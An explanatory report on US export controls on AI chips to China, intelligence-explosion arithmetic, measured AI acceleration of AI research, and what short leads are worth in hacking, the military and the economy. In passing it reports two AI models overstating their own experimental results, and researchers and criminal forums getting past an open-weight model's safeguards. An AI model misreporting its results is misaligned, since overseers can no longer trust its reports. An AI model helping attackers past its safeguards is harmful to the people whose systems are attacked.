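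China's apparent progress in some older evidence relied partly on foreign-made parts. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C. A teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, and McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's 2026 chips, which rely much more on SMIC, have a lower rated performance than the 910C. The best Nvidia chip is now about seven times as fast on paper, and Epoch expects that to reach 17.5 times next year.

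The AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s if American enforcement stayed mediocre. Strict enforcement that also covered equipment and components might delay this until the late 2030s. Forecasts that far ahead are little more than informed guesses, and the group strongly favours stricter controls. But Epoch also estimates that Chinese factories are unlikely to close the compute gap before 2030.

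### Smuggled and licensed chips

Foreign chips could narrow the gap much sooner. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, 1.5 gigawatts would run between 750,000 and 1 million chips. Most are probably faster than anything Huawei makes, so the smuggled chips may provide at least as much computing power as a year of Huawei's output.

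SemiAnalysis bases its 1.5-gigawatt estimate partly on public trade data. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending it. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it went first, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The category includes ordinary servers that exporters may legally sell to China, but the shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which suggests AI servers. The suspicious trade comes to at least $11 billion in 2026. SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip trade, kept some of its evidence for subscribers, so outsiders can check the trade figures but not the full estimate. American prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to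 China, according to Anthropic.

Legal sales can weaken denial as much as smuggling does, and a single licensing decision could undo several years of it. An H200 performs about as many calculations a second as an H100. If suppliers had delivered all the H200-class chips that BIS had approved by May, those chips would therefore have added about as much computing power as Huawei will make in all of 2026. McGuire calculated that a larger sale of three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

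CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that the success of export controls depends on preventing both large-scale smuggling and a workable Chinese alternative from Huawei and SMIC. It predicts that the controls will at best slow China's efforts on both fronts.

### Pooling chips in one project

China could also offset a national shortage by concentrating its chips, because the quality of its best model depends on how much computing power one developer has. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than a single training run.

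The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. But Google, probably the largest single developer, had only about 15% of the world total, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the formula, that 15-to-1 gap gives a lead of almost 13 months. In the group's scenario for 2027, China has put 10% of the world's chips into one national project, and the leading American company has 15% to 20%. That gap is at most 2 to 1, which gives a lead of about three months. With a six-month idea delay included, the lag is between 4.5 and six months, which is within the group's forecast of three to six months through 2028.

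By this arithmetic, pooling could take away about ten months of lead, three times as much as doubling the national compute gap would add. But pooling would be difficult. In the scenario, China begins in 2026, yet at the end of that year Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI were still building rival models. Beijing would have to take chips from companies that need them to serve customers. Many of those chips are in different cities or in rented data centres abroad, and they come from several designers whose products do not work well together. Huawei is building systems that link as many as 8,192 of its chips, but Epoch AI notes that data travelling between distant chips has to pass through shared and possibly congested connections, so the pooled chips may perform well below their combined capacity.

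American licensing decisions can make pooling easier. If China's four largest internet companies had split McGuire's three million H200s equally, each would have had 750,000. One company could have put its share in a single data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest in operation when he wrote.

Pooling would also leave China with fewer chips for everything else. At Parrack's ratio of nine to one, China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine. If each devoted half a unit to AI research, China would have half a unit left for running models in its economy and armed forces, and the United States would have 8.5, or 17 times as much. The United States could also pool its chips, and if both countries did so completely, the gap between their projects would return to the national ratio. On the AI Futures Project's figures, that ratio was 5 to 1, equivalent to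 a lead of 7.6 months.

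## When does a small lead grow into a large one?

Supporters of compute denial often argue that a lead of six or nine months will grow, though it may seem too short to justify the drawbacks of denial. They say that once AI does most of the work of AI research, a developer that is slightly ahead will improve faster than its rivals. A stronger version of the claim is that a lead is worthwhile only if it compounds in this way.

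### The lag and the takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classic form of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and asked whether one project could finish its takeoff before the next project started its own. It could if the lag between the two projects were longer than the takeoff.

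If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader would almost certainly finish alone, because even a close follower is usually months behind. For example, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik. If a takeoff lasts decades, many projects would go through it at the same time. A takeoff of months or a few years could have either outcome.

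Bostrom also gave a rule for how fast a takeoff would go:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort spent on improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI itself supplies most of the optimisation power, each improvement increases the optimisation power available for the next one. Progress then accelerates, unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly.

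On this view, a few extra months of lead matter most when the takeoff lasts about as long as the lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and could extend that to nine by doubling the compute gap. If the takeoff lasts two weeks, a six-month lead is already more than enough for the United States to finish before China starts. If it lasts ten years, neither lead is enough. If it lasts eight months, only the nine-month lead is enough. Nobody knows how long a takeoff would last, so the extra months are partly insurance.

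### Steady and accelerating growth

Bostrom's comparison is all or nothing, but a gap can also widen gradually. How much it widens depends on the shape of growth. Let C stand for capability. Steady growth and self-accelerating growth follow two different equations:

steady: dC/dt = kC

accelerating: dC/dt = kC²

In the first equation, capability grows by the same percentage every month. In the second, the percentage rises along with capability, because better AI does better research. One solution of the second equation is C = 1/(24 − t), where C is capability and t is time in months. Capability doubles in the first 12 months, again in the next six, and again in the next three.

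A follower six months behind on the same path has a capability of 1/(30 − t). The table shows how many times more capable the leader is. For comparison, the steady case starts at the same growth rate, about 4% a month.

| Month | Steady growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 23 | 1.3 | 7 |

The lag is six months in every row, so self-improvement on its own widens the capability gap that each month of lead produces but doesn't lengthen the lead itself. At month 23, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's equals one plus the lag in months, so a one-month lead gives a ratio of 2 and a nine-month lead gives a ratio of 10.

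The formula reaches infinity at month 24, but real progress has to slow down at some point for lack of chips, data or better ideas. Suppose it stops at the level the leader reaches in month 23. The follower catches up in month 29. The leader is at least twice as capable as the follower from month 18 to month 28, but at least four times as capable only from month 22 to month 26.

The leader has to use its fourfold advantage within those four months. A plan that needs new factories or a re-equipped army would probably take too long. The leader would have even less time if it slowed down for safety work, or if a rival who feared the explosion sabotaged its data centres.

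### Hoarded ideas in a slower takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a lead of months could be enough for such an advantage, even without a sudden explosion in AI capabilities. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution sped up 10 to 100 times.

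Kokotajlo first argued from history that, several times in the past 300 years, a great power with a 30-year technological lead over everyone else could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a 30-year lead shrinks to between four months and three years. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world.

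He then showed how one project could get that far ahead. In his model, each project discovers innovations and either publishes or hoards them. It can use its own hoard and everything public, but not its rivals' hoards. The project with the largest hoard therefore leads, even if the rest of the world combined invents more.

Rivals would obtain some of the leader's advances through leaks, spies and easily copied products. Kokotajlo expected these channels to work only a little faster than they do today, because they depend on people and institutions, which would not speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but he thought technology leaks much more easily from an entire economy than from one AI company.

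The historical step is open to doubt. German tanks sent back to 1910 would have needed fuel and parts that Europe could not then have supplied. An army with better technology also wins battles more reliably than it gains control. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, most of the heavy weapons there dated from a war that had ended in 1989. The United States left 20 years later without having achieved its political aims.

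Kokotajlo later identified a different flaw, which was that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 60 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains ten ideas a month, the lead is six months. If everyone's research then speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 100 ideas a month, and the same 60 ideas give a lead of only 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need to hoard 600 ideas.

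He compared the two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows but they stay three seconds apart, as on the accelerating curve above. If 90% of their acceleration instead comes from a strong tailwind, which stands for public discoveries that both can use, the distance grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks greatly.

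The correction weakened Kokotajlo's conclusion but didn't reverse it. He still believed that the lead needed for a decisive advantage gets shorter as progress speeds up, and he thought that a company doing about 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff could probably gain such an advantage. Whether a small lead grows therefore depends heavily on the share of progress that stays private. That share has risen since 2019 as American developers have published less, though distillation tends to lower it.

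The value of secrecy also depends on how fast ideas leak compared with how fast new ones appear. At the historical pace of progress, a follower who gets ideas six months late needs about 1.7 times as much computing power to match the leader's results. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, the follower would need 3.2 times as much. If research accelerates while ideas keep leaking through spies and job moves at the present pace, the same number of months of secrecy will protect a larger advantage.

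### When research can speed itself up

The accelerating curve was based on the assumption that better AI makes research faster and faster. In a software-only intelligence explosion, this would happen on a fixed stock of chips, as AI found better training methods and used them to build better AI researchers. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and published by the research organisation Forethought, explains what such an explosion would require.

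If AIs did AI research, each gain in software efficiency would let the same chips run more copies of them, or smarter ones, which would increase the research effort. But they would find the easy improvements first, so each further doubling of efficiency would take more work than the last. Eth and Davidson summarise the balance between these effects in one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Efficiency therefore grows in proportion to cumulative effort raised to the power r.

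If AI does all the research, the effort it puts in each month is proportional to S. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for all five (a 32-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 19.7 months | 59 months |
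| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 17 months |

Small differences in r have large effects, and the evidence leaves its value uncertain. Some of the evidence comes from records of how human research effort improved software in fields such as computer vision. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a middle value of 1.2, which is only just above the threshold.

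By one estimate, there is about a 60% chance that a software explosion would squeeze more than three years of ordinary progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would squeeze in more than ten. Both figures apply only once AI can do all the research, and both depend heavily on judgement. At the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, a six-month lag is worth seven points. The same lag would be worth 21 points if a year brought three years of progress, and 70 if it brought ten.

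### Experiments need chips

Many researchers doubt that AI software progress can accelerate rapidly without more chips, because testing each new idea requires training models. A million AI systems doing research on the same chips as before might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this kind of bottleneck with a formula for how two inputs combine:

research speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

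Here K is the computing power for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, both relative to today. ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If computing power stays fixed and ρ is negative, there is a limit to how much extra labour can speed up research. Even with unlimited labour, research could go at most 2 times as fast if ρ is −1, 4 times if it is −0.5, and 32 times if it is −0.2. If ρ is zero, there is no upper limit, and a hundredfold increase in labour makes research ten times as fast.

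In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether labour can replace computing power in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, it could. When they assumed that useful experiments must be about as large as the best current models, each input became a bottleneck for the other. The dispute is therefore partly about whether small experiments are good enough. Davidson has argued that they often are, and that better AI researchers would choose their experiments more carefully. As training methods become more efficient, the same chips can also run more experiments of a given quality.

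If the sceptics are right, an explosion is less likely, but chips matter more to any acceleration that does happen. In the earlier example, a follower six months behind on the accelerating curve trails by a factor of 2 at month 18 and 7 at month 23. If research speed is proportional to computing power, and the follower has half the leader's computing power and cannot copy its work, it trails by a factor of 3 at month 18 and more than 15 at month 23. It reaches the leader's month-23 level in month 52, so its lag has grown from six months to 29.

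This is the only case here in which the lead itself compounds in months. It is extreme, since real followers copy a great deal. Still, it shows that the side with fewer chips also improves more slowly, which the earlier lag formula leaves out.

Chips would matter even if experiments did not, because AI systems that do research also run on chips. A developer with twice the computing power can run twice as many of these systems. Compute denial loses its effect only if a developer can make large advances with few experiments and a small number of very capable systems.

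### Anthropic's faster year

Until this autumn, most evidence on whether AI was already speeding up AI research came from the developers' own surveys and code counts. Anthropic, for example, reported an eightfold rise in code output. If its researchers had previously spent half their time coding, that rise would make them about 2.8 times as productive under a standard economic model, according to the METR researcher Thomas Kwa. But if more code can't substitute for the other half of their work, even instant coding would at most double their productivity. Progress also speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because they still need chips.

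According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, there was extremely limited evidence available in April on how much Claude Mythos Preview had accelerated research.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

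The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, including scores for models that the company has not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

| Basis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
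| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, that guess means AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, and people were still doing research, with much more help from AI.

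Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and its staff have been willing to contradict the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's models from July had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, though the company thought they had not.

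METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later gains look bigger, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A third possibility is that Anthropic really has accelerated more than its rivals. It would then be pulling away from OpenAI and Google as well as from Moonshot, and the American lead would be mainly Anthropic's.

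### A faster pace or a rising one

If the lag between developers stays fixed in months, the capability gap keeps widening only if the pace of progress keeps rising. If American developers moved permanently from 14 points a year on Epoch's index to 28, a six-month lag would equal 14 points instead of seven, and the gap would then stay at 14.

METR's data cover about a year of faster progress, which is too little to tell whether the rate has settled at a higher level or is still rising. The scores of internal models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

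The case for continued acceleration depends mostly on whether bottlenecks could stop it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so this finding is one of the hardest to check.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also argues that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had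 met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Forecasters had not expected such a large speed-up so soon. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A large surprise is a reason to take further acceleration seriously and to distrust confident forecasts in either direction.

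### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about how it uses AI in research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, though OpenAI's supply of chips had grown too.

The agents mostly wrote code, fixed technical problems and watched training runs. Very little of their output was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed human intervention. OpenAI named computing power as another limit, which may matter more as AI removes the others.

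A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), found that in October agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks of two to four hours, twice the share in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models.

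That unevenness limits how fast the whole process can go. Suppose AI makes nine-tenths of a project 20 times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest. The project then takes 0.9/20 + 0.1, or about 0.145 of the original time, so it goes about seven times as fast. Making the automated part instant would raise that to ten. Any further gain has to come from speeding up the part that AI does badly.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that popular forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam compares the length of tasks that agents inside OpenAI complete 80% of the time with the length that benchmark trends imply. For the same models, the benchmark figure was 33 times as long. For the frontier on 1 September, the trend implied 26.7 hours, 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI.

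Much of the difference comes from what each side measures. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can grade, and real research is messier. Researchers also sometimes give agents tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. The tasks agents can handle are also much shorter if the required success rate is 80% rather than 50%. Agents nearly reach 50% on OpenAI's tasks of two to four hours.

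Naam and METR disagree less than their headlines suggest. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR calls the connection to wider ability uncertain. AI could have doubled the pace of one kind of progress while remaining unreliable at ordinary research work. A lead can compound only if the gains reach the slowest parts of research, and the data from OpenAI show gains in only some of those parts.

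### Can AI invent the next method?

A software explosion would depend on better training methods, so the ability to invent them matters more than the ability to write code. Epoch AI tested this ability directly in October in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the human method and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results.

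Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent. The test also covered only one method. A model that rarely invents anything could still matter if a developer ran 10,000 copies of it and could reliably spot the rare success. That search would need many experiments, and therefore many chips.

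Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar contest in which agents had to improve a training process without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones. The company was most struck by how the models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they worked and how they interpreted noisy results. If models differ more in research skill than in chat or coding skill, a small lead in general ability could mean a larger lead in automated research.

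Agents have also struggled to judge their own work. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a Princeton project called CRUX, in which agents worked on research questions that human scientists had studied but not yet published on. Those scientists then graded the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering for two questions, but the scientists rejected both papers.

These tests used models from mid-2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones. The results are evidence that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived by then, but they are only weak evidence about 2027. Until AI can reliably invent methods, the leader's advantage comes from making its human researchers faster, and that advantage is harder to keep.

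### Who can buy the speed-up

A follower can also use AI to speed up its research. Chinese developers have their own models and can use public American ones through proxies, so they get any speed-up from the American models soon after release. The leader keeps only the extra speed from its unreleased models, plus whatever it gains from running more copies.

The number of copies depends on chips. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. By October, the median had reached $2,400, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 a day. At the October median, 1,000 researchers would use about $2.4 million of AI a day, or almost $900 million a year.

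Parrack estimates that a leading Chinese developer has perhaps 2/7 of the computing power of its American counterpart. It could devote as much computing power as the American company to AI systems that do research, but it would then have far fewer chips left for experiments, training and customers. Tighter denial would make that choice harder, and so would slow AI-driven research in China well before anyone could say whether an intelligence explosion had begun.

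## What is a lead of months worth without an intelligence explosion?

If AI never sharply speeds up AI research, a lead is worth only what its holder can do before the rival catches up. That depends on the adoption lag, the time between having a capable model and putting it to wide military or economic use. A software company can start using a new model the day it comes out, but an air force may need ten years to build an aircraft around one. Hacking has one of the shortest adoption lags, and in 2026 it provided the clearest test so far of what a lead of a few months can achieve.

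### Claude Mythos Preview's head start

Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in software and build working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic released it to selected organisations on 7 April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic (2026) listed Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. About 50 organisations had access at the start, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June.

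Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AISI, also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

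The lead over other American companies was smaller. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* relayed a report that OpenAI was about six months behind. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, was about three months ahead of Epoch's trend, which put it about four months of ordinary progress behind Mythos.

Epoch's index mostly measures how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. The improvement in finding flaws is less clear. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so defenders may have found more flaws partly because they searched more.

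### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

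Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which companies everywhere depend on and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. This is how far the work had got by 22 May:

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
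| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had reported some of these without the human check, at the maintainers' request. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, since most reports were recent.

The head start lasted about as long as the normal timetable for repairing flaws. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it or, if a patch is ready sooner, about 45 days after the patch. A flaw found on 7 April and patched just before the 6 July deadline would stay secret until about 20 August to give users time to update. A Chinese developer launched a model with similar skills that same month.

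Defenders did not always need the best model. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. Those flaws may have been less serious on average, but Anthropic says the customers moved faster than the open-source volunteers largely because they were fixing their own code. Having more maintainers might have improved open-source security as much as a longer lead would have.

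### How long the head start lasted

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 in August, after training it specifically on hacking tasks. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues said that models with Mythos Preview's abilities "have now arrived".

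Other tests showed a larger gap. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar test. US government testers put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, which would make it roughly equal to those available in April.

Z.AI's own results were more favorable to its model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test based on known flaws. But Epoch considers CyberGym almost useless for comparing the best models, because they already score near its practical maximum. GLM-5.3 scored below the other two models on ExploitBench, a harder test.

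Long attacks on whole networks took a little longer to match. Moonshot's Kimi K3 rarely completed the 32-step attack in a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, who noted in July that four publicly released closed models had already done so. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, performed about as well as Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5, on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 was modestly better than Anthropic's April model, Mythos Preview, so Moonshot had probably passed Mythos Preview by October.

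The head start over China therefore lasted four to six months, depending on the skill. If Epoch's old trend had continued, the best models anywhere would not have reached Mythos Preview's level until November. Chinese developers reached it sooner, so even an unusually large jump produced a lead no longer than the ordinary lag.

Criminals gained access too, because Z.AI and Moonshot let anyone download their models. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Hackers on Russian-language forums had already discussed how easily they could do the same with GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and that time ends when a developer in any country releases the first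 comparable open-weight model.

A lead of a few months was still valuable because hundreds of serious flaws in browsers, networks and operating systems have been permanently fixed. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get deeper into critical American infrastructure. Intruders can stay hidden in a network for years, so a rival could do lasting damage with a lead of only a few weeks. A short lead is most valuable when the leader can use it to finish work whose results outlast the lead.

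### Years or weeks to reach the field

Most military uses of AI take longer to field than hacking does. An article in The Cipher Brief, an online national security publication, calls a lead of three to seven months "effectively meaningless" for military purposes, because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. But Anthropic claims that a government could field a new ability in targeting, hacking or the control of drone swarms "in weeks, not years". Neither offers data on how long fielding has taken.

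A long adoption lag does not by itself make a lead worthless. If both countries need five years to put a model to military use, the one that gets it six months earlier will also field it six months earlier. What can cancel the lead is a difference between their adoption lags:

lead in the field = lead in models + follower's adoption lag − leader's adoption lag

Suppose the United States is six months ahead in AI models but needs 36 months to field a new model, while China needs 24. China would then field an equally capable model six months before the United States.

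Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that a three-month lead can disappear quickly if the other side is better at using AI in operations. He thinks the Pentagon has enough AI technology but struggles to turn prototypes into systems that commanders trust. That work requires clean data, secure computers, clear legal authority and connections to older equipment not designed for AI.

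Politics can add to the delay. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, but it refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries. A national lead is worth less to the armed forces when they are in a dispute with the company that holds it.

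The time the US military takes to field new technology varies widely. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to pick out objects in drone video, and its software was in use in the Middle East by December, eight months later. But the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that major weapons programmes were taking almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable version.

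The adoption lags below are rough judgements based on cases like these:

| Use | What must already exist | Likely adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking and defending networks | Chips and skilled operators | Days to weeks |
| Intelligence analysis and planning | A secure network that can run the model | Weeks to months |
| New software for drones already in service | Suitable chips on the drones, and field testing | Weeks in wartime, up to a year or more in peacetime |
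| New aircraft, ships and missiles designed around AI | Factories, test ranges and trained crews | 5 to 12 years or more |

Anthropic's claim fits the first two rows and sometimes the third, but only after the armed forces have connected a model to their command network, which may take years. After that, installing a better model is close to a software update. A lead in models is therefore worth most to a country that was already using AI heavily.

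Even then, the best model may be of little use at the front. An enemy will try to cut the links to distant data centres. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them into weapons. A model small enough to run on a drone is far less capable than the best one, whichever country made it. Chinese forces already use DeepSeek's models to coordinate unmanned vehicles, according to Anthropic. For jobs like that, a good enough model that soldiers have practised with may be more useful than a better one that arrived last month.

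### The case that adoption decides national power

The argument about adoption lags applies even more strongly to the economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through their whole economy than by inventing it first or dominating the industry that produces it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically. Ding attributes this largely to the many American mechanical engineers who carried new machine tools from one industry to the next.

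Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and getting those products adopted, and they expect adoption to take decades. Electricity is one of their examples. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the economist Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery around 1900. They did not supply half until about 1920. Many owners had swapped a steam engine for one large motor, which gained them little. The big savings came after they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory.

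If AI takes 40 years to spread, a six-month lead is little more than 1% of the process, but it could still be worth a lot of money. Suppose AI eventually adds 30% to a country's output, spread evenly over 20 years. A country that started six months earlier would gain 0.75% of its original output each year until the process ended, or $225 billion a year for a $30 trillion economy.

That sum assumes that a lead in models makes the whole economy start adopting AI sooner, which is doubtful. A hospital that has not yet bought last year's model is not holding out for a better one. The United States has the best models, but Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as The Cipher Brief reports it, ranked the country 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28%, behind Singapore at 61% and the United Arab Emirates at 54%. Anthropic, which wants a long American lead, concedes that China could make up for weaker models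 by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply around the world.

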